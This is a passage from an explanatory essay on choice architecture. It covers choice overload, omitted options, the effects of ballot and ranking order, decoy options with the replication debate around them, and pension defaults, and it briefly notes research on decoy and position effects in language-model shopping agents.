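Experiments don't consistently show that too many options overwhelm people. People who make this claim often cite a jam experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper. According to The Psychologist, 30% of people offered six jams bought one, compared with 3% of those offered 24. Later experiments often failed to find the effect. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010, *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants and found that the average effect of a larger choice was "virtually zero". Results varied a great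 deal between experiments, but Scheibehenne and colleagues could not identify conditions that reliably produced overload.

In *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), by contrast, found a significant overall effect once they took into account the conditions that make overload more likely. These are a difficult decision, complex options, uncertainty about what one wants, and wanting mainly to get the choice over with. The two findings are compatible, because an average near zero can hide harm in some settings and benefit in others. Researchers still dispute whether anyone can predict which settings will produce harm and which will produce benefit.

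On either reading, a blanket claim that fewer options are better is wrong. A hurried person comparing complicated insurance policies may need a shorter list, but she is also less able to notice what someone has left off it. Overload concerns only the number of options, so it may justify cutting 24 jams to six, but it can't justify a shop's choosing the six with the highest margins. Nor can it justify the newspaper's hiding its free edition, since three subscription options are too few to overwhelm anyone.

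### Telling selection from rigging

Anyone who shortens a list has to leave out some good options, so an omission alone doesn't prove that the manager was steering the choice. The director can find out more by asking him what rule he used to select the options and which rejected option was best, and by getting a second list from someone else.

A useful rule would give the same list if another person applied it, as "the three cheapest venues with 300 seats within a mile of the station" would and "the most suitable venues" would not. Ideally she agrees the rule with him before he starts looking, because he could invent one afterwards to fit the list he wants. For example, if the hotel and the racecourse are the only venues with bedrooms, he can say he required bedrooms. She should then ask whether her guests need them.

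She can then ask the manager which rejected venue comes closest to what she wants, and why he rejected it. An honest answer would be the university, perhaps with the explanation that it is full that week, which she can check by phone. The question helps because he has to say something about the options he left out. If he knows about the university and says that nothing else was suitable, he has made a false claim, and the ordinary rule against lying applies. European consumer law also treats some omissions as misleading in themselves. But if he never looked beyond the two venues, he can answer truthfully and she still won't learn about the university.

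The director should therefore get a second list from someone with no stake in the result. That person should not have seen the first list, because the fault-tree experiments suggest that a ready-made list looks more complete than it is. The director then looks at the venues that appear only on the second list. Two honest people will often pick different venues, so a few differences are normal. If the venues missing from the first list are consistently better for her and worse for the manager, she has good reason to suspect rigging. No experiment described here has tested this procedure, though the school-merger study gives some reason to expect that supplying the missing material will change decisions.

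Making a second list takes time and isn't worth it for a small purchase. It is quicker for the chooser to write down what matters to her before she looks at the options. Hernandez, Costa Filho and colleagues (2023), in *The benefits of deciding now and not later*, describe rating a product's features in advance as an effective way to make people notice missing information. In their three experiments, people who decided a week after learning about a product noticed less of the missing information than people who decided right away. They also felt more confident and were less likely to put off the choice. So she should write her notes shortly before deciding, or keep them and reread them then.

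These checks help only if the chooser can act on what she finds. The director can tell her manager to add the university. Romer and Rosenthal's voters already know that a cheaper bridge is possible, but this doesn't help them unless someone else can put that bridge on the ballot or the law gives them a better fallback if they vote no.

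## Checking the order of the options

Even if the charity director persuades the events manager to list all five venues, the manager can still put the hotel first and the university fourth. The order wouldn't matter if she compared every venue with equal care, but people often don't.

Someone reading a list of five venues may stop at the first one that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. If each venue has a 40% chance of satisfying her, she picks the first 40% of the time. She reaches the second only in the other 60% of cases, so she picks it 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4), and she picks the fifth 5% of the time. She therefore picks the first nearly eight times as often as the fifth, even though the venues are equally good.

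She may instead read to the end but think less about each venue as she goes. *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes* (Miller and Krosnick, 1998) argues that people mostly look for reasons to choose an option and find fewer as they tire, which favors options near the top of the list. If she can think only of objections, fatigue favors options near the bottom, because she thinks of fewer objections to them. People who hear a list read aloud tend to pick the last option, so a waiter reciting the specials may steer diners differently from a printed menu.

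Or she may take the order as advice and assume that the manager put the best venue first. He actually put the hotel first to earn loyalty points, but he said nothing about how he ordered the list.

### The position model

Researchers who study search engines often use a simple model of position:

P(choosing item i in slot k) = eₖ × aᵢ

Here eₖ is the probability that a person examines slot k, and aᵢ is the item's appeal, meaning the probability that someone who examines it chooses it. If an item has an appeal of 0.4, 36% of people choose it in a slot that 90% examine (0.9 × 0.4), but only 12% choose it in a slot that 30% examine. Moving it from the second of these slots to the first triples its acceptance rate. No item in the less-examined slot could reach 36%, because only 30% of people would examine it.

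This makes popularity a poor guide to quality. Suppose 90% of visitors examine the upper slot and 30% examine the lower one. If the upper item has an appeal of 0.4 and the lower item 0.9, the upper item sells to 36% of visitors and the lower item to 27%. A shop that sorts by sales will keep the worse item on top, and the sales figures will seem to justify its place. Dividing each item's sales rate by its slot's examination rate recovers the true appeal (0.36 ÷ 0.9 = 0.4, and 0.27 ÷ 0.3 = 0.9). The shop can estimate the examination rates by shuffling the items for some visitors.

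The model treats a venue's appeal as fixed, but if the director takes a high rank as a recommendation, moving a venue up also raises its appeal. The model also assumes that the director's chance of examining a slot doesn't depend on what is above it. If she stops at the first acceptable venue, a good one at the top makes her less likely to look at the second.

### Names on a ballot

Some American states print candidates' names in different orders in different places, so researchers can compare how the same candidate does in different positions. Miller and Krosnick did this with the 1992 elections in Ohio's three largest counties. Officials there listed the names alphabetically in the first precinct, then moved the top name to the bottom for each following precinct. Although this rotation is not random, the groups of precincts with different orders were about as similar in turnout and registration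 as random groups would be.

The order of candidates' names had a statistically significant effect in 57 of 118 races (48%). Nearly all of these effects favoured candidates listed near the top, and candidates gained 2.33 percentage points on average from being listed first instead of last. That average covers only the significant effects, so it overstates the typical gain across all the races.

California provides a stronger test because it randomises the order of candidates on the ballot. Since 1975 the state has drawn the letters of the alphabet at random and ordered candidates by the resulting alphabet. For statewide offices, officials use that order in the first of 80 districts and rotate the names through the rest. In *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, Ho and Imai (2008) studied 473 candidates in races from 1978 to 2002, comparing each candidate's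 vote share when listed first with the same candidate's share in all other positions.

| Candidates | Gain from first place, general elections | Gain from first place, primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.05 points | 1.89 points |
| Republican | −0.06 points | 2.16 points |
| Libertarian | 0.23 points | 6.59 points |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 points | 3.44 points |

The figures for Democrats and Republicans in general elections are indistinguishable from zero. The Libertarian gain of 0.23 points is small but matters more to a party with few votes. In 7 of 59 primaries, the runner-up's gain from being listed first may have exceeded the winner's margin. Koppell and Steen (2004), in *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, similarly found that candidates in New York City's 1998 Democratic primary did best when listed first in 71 of 79 contests, and that the advantage exceeded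 the winning margin in seven.

In *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, Meredith and Salant (2013) tested whether order changed results by counting who won 7,846 elections for Californian city councils and school boards. An advantage larger than the winning margin wouldn't have proved this, because the winner may not have been listed first. In these local races, the state's random alphabet sets one order for every precinct, so all voters see the same candidate first. That candidate won 55.1% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if order had no effect, so in nearly 5% of elections the top candidate won because of position. Candidates in the middle did worst, winning about 2.5 percentage points less often than expected, while the last position was roughly neutral.

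Meredith and Salant also tested whether satisficing could explain the results. Many of these elections filled two or three seats and gave each voter that many votes. Someone who works down the list and stops when she runs out of votes always reaches the second name with a vote left, so the first and second candidates should win equally often. But in races with at least two winners and two losers, the first won 52.3% of the time and the second 45.4%. Stopping early can't be the whole explanation, unless many voters didn't realise they had more than one vote. Greater attention to the first name could account for the rest, but we can't tell from election returns how carefully people read.

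### Why obscure contests show larger effects

A voter who already supports a presidential candidate will look for his name wherever it is on the ballot. In the position model, her chance of examining his slot is close to 1. The same voter may then have to choose between two candidates for judge she has never heard of. Reading both names won't tell her much, and she may pick the first just to finish voting.

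In Franklin County, Ohio, being listed first added about 5 percentage points to a candidate's vote share in each of two state supreme court races. In the presidential race on the same day, the difference between first and last place in the county was less than half a point for both Bill Clinton and George H. W. Bush, and neither difference was statistically significant. Across the three counties, Miller and Krosnick found larger effects in races without party labels on the ballot and in races that newspapers had covered less.

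Party labels also help explain the Californian pattern. In a general election, a voter who knows nothing about the candidates for treasurer can still choose the Democrat or the Republican. In a primary, all her options may belong to the same party, so the label doesn't help. In Ho and Imai's explanation, a voter continues down the list only if she expects the next name to be worth the effort.

A lack of information doesn't explain every difference, though. Meredith and Salant found that the advantage of being listed first did not differ significantly between purely local elections and those held alongside statewide ones. The combined elections should attract more people who know little about the school board, since many come to vote for governor or president.

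### The New Jersey county line

New Jersey's primary ballots combined order with grouping. Most counties printed a grid that placed the county party's endorsed candidates together in one column or row, known as the county line. The names and offices were all accurate, but an unendorsed candidate for the Senate could appear several columns away from the endorsed one, sometimes beside candidates for unrelated offices.

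Andy Kim, then a congressman running for the Senate, and two other candidates challenged this design in *Kim v. Hanlon*. In March 2024 a federal judge ordered counties to group candidates by office for that year's Democratic primary, and to draw the order separately for each office so that every candidate had an equal chance of being listed first. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in April, and in 2025 the state passed a law ending the county line.

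The change removed the party's control over where its challengers appeared, but one candidate still comes first in each group. It is also hard to tell how much of the line's advantage came from position, because the line also placed little-known candidates with famous ones and showed whom the party had endorsed. Both could win votes in any order. Comparing candidates on and off the line therefore measures the effect of the whole design, along with whatever made the party endorse some of them.

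### Hotel rankings

A travel site normally puts the hotels that customers are predicted to like near the top, so high-ranked hotels would sell well even if rank itself had no effect. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, separated the effect of rank from the appeal of the hotels with data from an experiment at Expedia. Some customers saw Expedia's usual ranking, and others saw hotels in random order. The data covered 166,036 searches over eight months.

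In the random list, customers clicked more often on hotels near the top, but a hotel's position made no difference to whether they booked it after clicking. This fits the position model well, since rank changed which hotels people examined but not how much they liked them. It also counts against the idea that customers took rank as advice, at least once they had seen a hotel's details. In Expedia's usual ranking, position appeared to affect both clicks and bookings after a click. Anyone with only those data would have overestimated the effect of order, because the better hotels were already near the top.

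Ursu found further evidence in advertisements for discounted, unnamed hotels that Expedia inserted at certain positions. An advertisement pushed the hotels below it down the page for reasons unrelated to their quality, and customers clicked on them less. She concluded that a lower position makes a hotel harder to find, and estimated the average cost of moving down one position at $2.64. Earlier estimates, made without random rankings, were typically higher, up to $35.

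### Search results and votes

In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested whether rankings could also change political preferences. Across five experiments, 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India used a mock search engine to read about candidates. Everyone in an experiment could reach the same web pages. Pages favouring one candidate came first for some participants, pages favouring the opponent came first for others, and a control group saw a mixed order.

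Epstein and Robertson reported that biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more. Their main measure is the proportional increase in a candidate's supporters, so a rise from 50 to 60 people in a group of 100 counts as a 20% shift.

The conditions also favoured a large effect. The American participants read about an Australian election, so most knew little about the candidates, and they stated their preferences again immediately after one session. Real voters also hear from friends, newspapers and campaigns. The Indian experiment tested real voters during the 2014 national election and found a smaller effect. None of the experiments shows that a search company has biased its rankings to help a candidate, or that a shift in preferences lasts until polling day.

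The same team found the basic result again in later work. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) found a shift of about 39% on their measure, close to the 37% in a comparable earlier experiment. Warning people about the bias reduced the shift to about 22%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to about 14%. Alternating between results that favoured each candidate eliminated the shift.

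*This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws and colleagues, 2021), a later study by another team, raises doubts about the mechanism. People with mild opinions on debated topics saw a balanced set of search results in more or less biased orders. The order had no detectable effect on how much their attitudes changed. Exploratory analysis suggested that people moved towards whichever view was most common among the pages they had read. A ranking may therefore change opinions mainly by affecting which pages people read, with little extra effect from which they read first. If so, the danger is greatest when there are too many results to read and the first page represents only one side.

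### Food on a menu

In *Nudge to nobesity II*, Eran Dayan and Maya Bar-Hillel (2011) found that an item's position on a menu affects how often people order it, even when the menu is short enough to read in full. They asked students to order from different versions of a menu, then rearranged the menu of a café in Tel Aviv and compared what customers ordered. Items were up to twice as popular at the beginning or end of their category as in the middle.

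"Up to" means that most of the effects were smaller, and results from a single café can't show how large they would be elsewhere. But the direction matters when checking a list, because the bottom can also be a good position, and a designer who wants people to overlook an option may do better to put it in the middle. In the Californian local elections, candidates listed in the middle also did worst, although being listed last brought no advantage. Dayan and Bar-Hillel suggested using the effect to promote healthier choices, for example by putting sugary drinks in the middle of the drinks list and calorie-free ones at the ends.

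### Rotating or shuffling the options

The usual remedy is to vary the order. A single lottery gives every option the same chance of the best position, while rotation gives each option that position for an equal share of the people choosing. The two methods can produce different winners.

Suppose two candidates are running, and Alice would get 49% of the vote if order had no effect. Being listed first adds 2 points to her share, and being listed second subtracts 2. If a lottery puts her first on every ballot, she gets 51% and wins an election she would otherwise have lost. If officials put her first in half the precincts, she gets 51% there and 47% in the others, for an average of 49%, and she loses. The lottery gave both candidates the same chance of being listed first, but its result still decided the election. *Election by Lottery* (Miller, 2012) makes this point about procedures that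 aren't designed to favour anyone.

Rotation makes the votes that candidates gain from first place cancel out, although individual voters still favour the first name. This requires the candidates to gain about equally from first place and the precincts to be similar, and neither is guaranteed. Meredith and Salant found that in races with five or more candidates, stronger candidates gained more from the top position. Ho and Imai show that in California in 2000, the districts that listed George W. Bush first also had more registered Republicans. Ballot order couldn't have caused this imbalance, because voters had registered before they saw the ballot. An earlier analysis had estimated that Bush gained more than 9 points from being listed first instead of last. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all the other positions, the estimated gain fell to about 1 point and was no longer statistically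 significant. California had made only one random draw and then rotated the names through districts numbered from north to south. A separate draw for each district would have made such an imbalance much less likely.

Some procedures described as random are not. New Hampshire drew a letter for its 2008 presidential primary and listed the candidates alphabetically from that point. According to Ballot Access News, the letter was Z, so the list ran from A to Y, with Hillary Clinton fourth from the top of 21 Democrats and Barack Obama fourth from the bottom. Drawing another letter would still have kept most neighbouring names in the same order. In Russia's regional elections of March 2007, the party United Russia came first on the ballot in 8 of 14 regions, when a fair draw would have put it first in about two. Meredith and Salant put the probability of that happening by chance at less than 1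 in 2,000. An organisation that says it shuffles the options should therefore record the orders it used so that someone else can check them.

Varying the order on paper ballots costs money, because officials have to print several versions and count them correctly. Alaska's rotation in 1994 cost about $64,000, or $137 per precinct. Shuffling options on a screen costs almost nothing, whether they are subscription plans or the choices an AI agent presents to its overseer. Shuffling also lets the newspaper measure the order effect, by comparing how often readers choose the annual plan when it is at the top with how often they choose it when it is elsewhere in the list.

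Shuffling a list makes it less helpful to the reader when the order contains useful information. A customer looking through hundreds of hotels wants the suitable ones first. Ursu estimated that sorting hotels by their expected value to customers would make customers $28.69 better off on average, with at least 40% of that coming from easier searching. A long list is usually better sorted by a rule that the customer can see and change, such as price or distance. A random order is more suitable for a ballot, where the state should not recommend anyone, or for a short list whose items have no natural order.

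The charity director is choosing only once, so rotating the order can't average out its effect on her. Shuffling the five venues stops the manager from choosing which one benefits, but the first one may still get more of her attention. She can reduce that advantage by reading the list again from the bottom, or by comparing all five on price before moving on to the next feature. If her favourite then changes, she needs to compare them further.

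## Checking for decoy options

The newspaper could also add a decoy to its page, such as an annual plan without the mobile app. Suppose the page otherwise shows only the two paid plans, and the decoy costs $96, the same as the full annual plan. No reader has a reason to buy the decoy, because the full plan includes the app. The decoy still costs less than paying $10 a month, which comes to $120 a year.

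One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The full annual plan dominates the plan without the app, but the monthly plan does not. Marketing researchers call this arrangement asymmetric dominance. The target is the option the decoy helps, the competitor is the other option, and the attraction effect is the target's gain.

Suppose that 50 of every 100 readers choose the full annual plan when the only alternative is a monthly plan. With the decoy added, 60 choose the full annual plan, 39 the monthly plan and one the decoy. This breaks regularity, the rule that adding an option should never raise another option's share. If each reader ranked the plans and took her favourite, she might switch to the new plan, but adding it couldn't move her from the monthly plan to the full annual one. Here at least ten of every 100 readers have made that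 move, although neither plan has changed.

### The original experiments

In 1977 the psychologist Duncan Luce described regularity as the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not disproved. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, tried to disprove it. They gave 153 business students choices between cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets, and described each option by two attributes. One beer cost $1.80 for a six-pack and was rated 50 out of 100 for quality, while its competitor cost $2.60 and was rated 70. Some students also saw a decoy that was worse than the first beer but cheaper than the second.

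The target's share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, by 9.2 percentage points on average, and students chose the decoy only about 2% of the time. The average gain ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets, and it also depended on how the decoy was worse than the target.

| Example of a decoy for the $1.80 beer | How it compares with the target | Average gain across products |
|---|---|---|
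| $1.80, quality 40 | Same price, lower quality | 13 points |
| $1.80, quality 30 | Same price, much lower quality | 13 points |
| $2.20, quality 40 | Higher price, lower quality | 8 points |
| $2.20, quality 50 | Higher price, same quality | 4 points (not significant) |

Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. They picked the target 53% of the time, compared with 56% when a decoy was present. Huber and colleagues thought that students had repeated their earlier answers, which would hide part of the effect.

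One of several proposed explanations is that the decoy changes how large a difference looks. With only two beers, the competitor's 20-point lead in quality is the whole range of ratings. Adding a decoy rated 40 widens the range to 30 points, which makes the same lead look smaller. But a decoy rated 30 widened the range to 40 points and worked no better, so this can't be the full explanation.

Or people may compare the options in pairs, on price and on quality, and count the wins. Between the two original beers, the target wins on price and the competitor on quality. A decoy at $2.20 with a rating of 40 loses to the target on both price and quality but to the competitor only on quality, so the target now leads by three wins to two. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) derives the attraction effect formally from a similar change in how the options rank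 on each attribute. But counting wins doesn't fit the table well. The decoy at $1.80 with a rating of 40 ties with the target on price, so the target and competitor have two wins each, yet that kind of decoy helped the target most.

Third, people may avoid hard thinking. Choosing between cheap beer and good beer is harder than choosing between the target and the decoy, so a tired shopper may make only the easier comparison. People may also assume that every option on the list sells, and infer from the decoy that many buyers like something of its kind.

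### The compromise effect

An extra option can increase sales of a similar option without being worse than it. Huber and colleagues imagined a shop that sells camel hair jackets for $100 and $150 and adds one for $250. Nobody buys the new jacket, but the $150 one sells better. If the $250 jacket is hardly any nicer, it works as a decoy, because the $150 jacket very nearly dominates it. If it is much nicer, the $150 jacket benefits from the compromise effect, in which people who find it hard to choose tend to avoid the extremes and pick the middle option.

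Someone reviewing the shop should treat the two cases differently. A few customers may well want a very fine jacket at $250, so offering one is weak evidence of the shop's intentions. But nobody who understood the page would want a jacket that was worse than another at the same price.

### The replication dispute

For three decades, researchers reported the attraction effect in dozens of studies, nearly all of which described products in small tables of numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 experiments with more natural choices, such as jelly beans, fruit, films, hotel rooms shown in photographs, and cups of a soft drink that people could taste. The decoy might be a mouldy orange or a watered-down grape drink. None of the 19 produced a significant attraction effect. In one, adding a decoy water called Duck Fart significantly reduced the share choosing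 the target, Volvic water, from 70% to 52%.

Frederick and colleagues then kept the choice the same and changed only how they showed one attribute. They showed a gamble's chance of winning as either a percentage or the shaded part of a wheel, and a television's picture quality as either a rating or a photograph.

| Target | Share without and with decoy, numbers only | Share without and with decoy, one attribute as a picture |
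|---|---|---|
| 28% chance of $516 | 14% → 28% | 24% → 26% |
| 28% chance of $33 | 21% → 37% | 34% → 35% |
| Television at $350 | 33% → 57% | 53% → 35% |

All three gains in the numbers column are statistically significant, and none of the changes in the picture column is. In a repeat of the television experiment with 4,033 web users, the target's share barely changed with numbers (29% to 28%), because 16% of people chose the decoy. The attraction effect appeared only after the researchers subtracted the people they presumed had clicked at random. Across all their tests, Frederick and colleagues counted a significant effect in four of five cases with numbers alone, two of five where a picture or description accompanied the numbers, and none of 27 where people could experience an attribute directly.

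Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, reported 91 attempts to produce a decoy effect, using 73 sets of options from 23 product classes. Only 11 attempts produced a reliable effect, fewer than studies of that size should have found if the effect were general. The effect was substantially smaller when the options were presented with meaningful verbal descriptions or pictures. Selective publication inflated estimates for nudges, and it may have made decoys look more dependable too.

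The defenders answered that these were poor tests. In a passage quoted by Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016), Huber, Payne and Puto said that a decoy has less effect on people who already clearly prefer the target or the competitor. They also said that a decoy can fail because people have difficulty noticing that the target is better than the decoy. Simonson (2014), in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, argued that null results are unsurprising because other influences on a choice usually matter more than a decoy. He said that the effect often appears in well-designed studies and in reality, particularly when price is one of the attributes, and that most of Yang and Lynn's studies had not properly tested it. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014) that the effect occurs only if people see that one option is clearly better than the other.

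That objection is strong against some of the natural choices. In the hotel experiment, 13% of people picked the room that was supposed to be plainly worse, so they evidently judged the photographs differently from the researchers. The objection is much weaker against the gambles. Only one of the 324 people who saw wheels with a decoy chose the decoy, which suggests that almost everyone recognised it as the worse gamble, yet its presence did not increase the target's share of choices.

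Trendl, Stewart and Mullett tested the decoy effect in 2021 with choices between films. According to Rath and colleagues (2025), the experiment met all the conditions that Huber and his co-authors had listed and found an effect of precisely zero. Rath and colleagues suspect that the effect fails to appear in such cases because the target does not truly dominate the decoy. It is hard to establish that one film is worse than another in every respect a viewer cares about. But the same is true of most things people buy, so this defence also narrows the range of purchases in which a decoy could work.

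Decoys may work without numbers. In *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023), the effect was robust among 4,602 adults when a visible attribute was one that people perceive as an amount, and it reversed among 6,005 adults when the attribute was a difference in kind. The shaded wheels don't fit this pattern well, since a shaded area is an amount and the decoys next to the wheels had no effect. Still, a reviewer shouldn't dismiss a decoy merely because the page uses bars or stars instead of numbers.

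### Evidence from diamond sales

Online diamond shops are unusually well suited to the decoy effect because they list thousands of stones by weight, grade and price, and most buyers know little about diamonds. In *Profiting from the Decoy Effect* (2020), Wu and Cosguner tracked the sales of individual stones at a leading online jeweller. A one-carat stone could be the decoy for a 1.05-carat stone, for instance. They fitted a model to the sales data to estimate how likely buyers were to notice that one stone dominated another, and how much the better stone's sales rose when they did. Buyers had only an 11% to 25% chance of noticing, but sales of the better stone increased when they noticed.

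This supports the defenders, because real buyers were spending real money. It is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because a diamond that dominates its neighbours is also a bargain and would sell quickly anyway, and only the model's assumptions separate the decoy effect from the appeal of a low price. Buyers also seldom noticed decoys, which is a reason to expect smaller effects in a long catalogue than in the laboratory. Devine and colleagues (2025), who study decoys outside the laboratory, also worry that controlled tasks overstate the effect, because real purchases involve several biases at once.

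The diamond study also gives a reason not to infer a seller's motives from a dominated option alone. Prices changed constantly, and better stones sometimes cost less than worse ones, so dominated options could arise without anyone designing them.

### Language models as the choosers

A shopping assistant built on a language model often reads products as text, with prices and ratings as figures. Decoys work best on people when options are presented this way. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites work by Itzhak and co-authors that found the decoy effect in models trained to follow instructions. It puts the human effect at 20–30%, well above the 9 points found in the original experiments. According to *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), Bösch found in 2025 that decoys also shifted the product choices of AI agents that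 operate graphical interfaces.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) helps to explain when a model might be vulnerable. The researchers had models choose between two investments, then swapped their positions and asked again. When one investment dominated the other, the models picked it in all 1,260 comparisons. When one offered a higher return for more risk, position decided 14% of the choices, and when the two were equally good by the researchers' measure, it decided 42%. So the models recognised dominance and were most open to irrelevant influences when the trade-off was close. Huber and his co-authors set the same two conditions for decoys to work on people, though this experiment had no decoys because each list had only two options.

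Better models may not solve the problem. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested models on 140,000 product choices that included cues such as whether the buyer was paying with a gift card or from a bank account. Neither larger models nor more reasoning reliably reduced the influence of these cues. The paper did not test decoys.

### When a reviewer should worry

Checking for decoys means comparing each option with the others. An option is a decoy if one alternative is at least as good in every respect and another is not. An option that nearly meets this test also counts. If the newspaper charged $95 for the year without the app and $96 with it, hardly anyone would give up the app to save a dollar.

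A decoy is most concerning when the page gives the attributes as numbers, the trade-off between the two serious options is hard to settle, and the dominated option is easy to recognise. The newspaper's page meets all three conditions. It states every price, many readers don't know whether they will still want the paper in six months, and the two annual plans are next to each other at the same price. A reader who already knows she wants the paper for one month will ignore the decoy. A decoy is also unlikely to work well among the events manager's five venues, because the charity director judges them partly from photographs and visits.

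A decoy on the page may not have changed anyone's choice. To find out, the newspaper would have to remove it for a random half of its readers. With 1,000 readers in each half, the 95% confidence interval for a rise from 50% to 60% is about 6 to 14 percentage points. With 100 in each half, it is about −4 to 24 points, so the test could not rule out that the decoy had no effect.

A reviewer often needn't wait for such a test, because readers lose nothing when a dominated option is removed. If the newspaper wants to keep a plan that nobody buys, it should be able to explain the plan's purpose. A reader can run a rough version of the test herself by ignoring the plan that lacks the app and asking whether she would still pay for a year.

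### Padding the list

Suppose the charity director tells her events manager to bring her five of the city's dozen venues. He lists the hotel along with one that is too small, one too far away, one that costs twice her budget and one with no heating. These four take the places of better venues and make it look as if he had searched widely. They aren't decoys in the technical sense, because they needn't resemble the hotel and every reasonable venue may beat them.

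Padding, like any omission of better options, works even on a perfectly rational chooser, so the reviewer doesn't need an experiment. She needs evidence that the weak venues had no realistic chance of being chosen. She can check them against the requirements the director set beforehand, or look up how often anyone has chosen them from earlier lists. She also needs to show that a better venue was available and that the manager knew of it or could easily have found it. Without this evidence, the list may include four bad venues only because the city has little else to offer that week.

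Adding weak venues to a list that already includes the best ones mostly wastes the director's time. The psychological claim that the weak venues also made the hotel more attractive needs the same test as a decoy, in which some people see the weak venues and others don't. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) uses this design on an AI decision model called Jev, adding padding options to see whether they shift its choice between the original two.

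## Checking what happens if the person does nothing

Missing options, a slanted order and decoys affect only people who look at the page. If the newspaper reader's trial ends while she is on holiday, she gets the default, which the newspaper has set to a $96 annual subscription. Many readers who do look will also keep the default. Researchers give three main reasons: changing a default takes effort, people read it as a recommendation, and they see giving it up as a loss. Each reason implies that defaults will fail under different conditions.

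### Why people keep a default

Keeping the annual plan takes no work, while changing it takes at least a click and usually some thought. If people keep a default because changing it takes effort, it should have less effect when switching is easy, when the decision matters enough to be worth the trouble, or when people have time to think. Its effect should also fade over the months as people get round to changing it. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) reports four experiments, one on a nationally representative sample. Defaults that committed people to an action had a bigger advantage when people had less time to decide.

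A reader may also assume that the newspaper preselected the annual plan because it suits most people. If so, the default should fail when she distrusts the newspaper, and it may even backfire. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2019) reports that many registered donors in the Netherlands changed their status to non-donor when the country made organ donation the default. An implied recommendation can also influence people whom the default doesn't cover, which the effort of switching cannot explain.

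The third reason is that people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Suppose the reader values the freedom to cancel in any month at $30 a year, and the annual plan saves her $24. If nothing were preselected, she would pay monthly. But if she thinks of the annual plan as already hers, switching means losing the $24 saving to gain $30 of freedom. If losses count double, the $24 loss feels like $48, so she stays, and would switch only if the freedom were worth more than $48 to her. A default that works this way should fail when people have strong preferences or don't yet think of the default as theirs. A box that someone else ticked a moment ago probably influences them less than a plan they have held for years.

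These explanations call for different remedies. A one-click exit removes most of the effort but leaves the apparent recommendation in place. If the newspaper admits that it preselected the annual plan because it earns more that way, readers no longer have reason to take the preselection as advice, but changing the plan still takes as many clicks.

### Pension enrolment

Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health care and insurance company. Until April 1998, employees had to sign up to join its 401(k) plan, a workplace pension in which they invest part of their pay. From then on, the company enrolled new employees automatically and put 3% of their pay into a low-risk money market fund. They could change the rate or the fund, or leave the plan.

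Among employees with 3 to 15 months at the company, 37% of those hired before the change took part, compared with 86% of those hired after it. Most of the new employees did nothing more, and 61% had exactly the default rate and fund, a combination that only 1% of earlier employees had.

Effort explains part of this. Among participants hired after the change, the share at the exact default fell from 92% to 57% over 15 months, which is consistent with people putting off a complicated decision. But hardly anyone left the plan after the first month, so most people seem to have been content to save and undecided only about how to do it.

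The best evidence that people can read a default as a recommendation comes from employees hired before the change, who always had to pick their own fund. Those who joined the plan after the company made the money market fund the default for new hires were much more likely to put everything into that fund than those who had joined earlier. Madrian and Shea concluded that some of them had taken the default as investment advice.

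The default also led some employees to save less. Madrian and Shea estimated that about 12% of the new employees were saving at the 3% default but would otherwise have joined and picked another rate. Participation rose by 49 percentage points, but the average rate among participants fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. Multiplying these rates by participation gives the average for all employees, which rose only from about 2.7% of pay to 3.8%. Low earners were the most likely to stay at the exact default (74% of those on less than $20,000, compared with 30% of those on $70,000 to $79,000), so a badly chosen default harms them most.

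In the 2001 version of their paper, quoted in Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011), Madrian and Shea warned that within a few years such a default might leave total saving lower than under a plan that made employees decide. Later research has found a small gain. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) compared 62,430 people hired at nine firms in the year after their firm introduced an automatic policy with 55,937 hired in the year before. In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by 0.6% of income. Averaged over all nine firms, some of which also raised contributions automatically each year, the effect was less than a quarter of what one would have projected from employees' first year.

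One reason is that employees who have to sign up themselves gradually do so. A chart in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows participation among these employees rising from about 25% after one month to 80% after 20. People also change jobs, often before they have earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and those who left cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts. Beshears, Choi and Laibson (2018) found in *Potential vs. Realized Savings under Automatic Enrollment* that automatic enrolment raised balances by 4–5% of first-year pay after eight years, or roughly 0.6% a year.

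Nine firms are a small sample, and the effect might be larger in a country where people can't withdraw their pensions when they change jobs. Still, the gap between the early and late results suggests that judging a default by its first month can overstate its lasting effect, because some people who accepted would have done so later anyway, and some of the others later reverse their choice.

### Registered consent and donated organs

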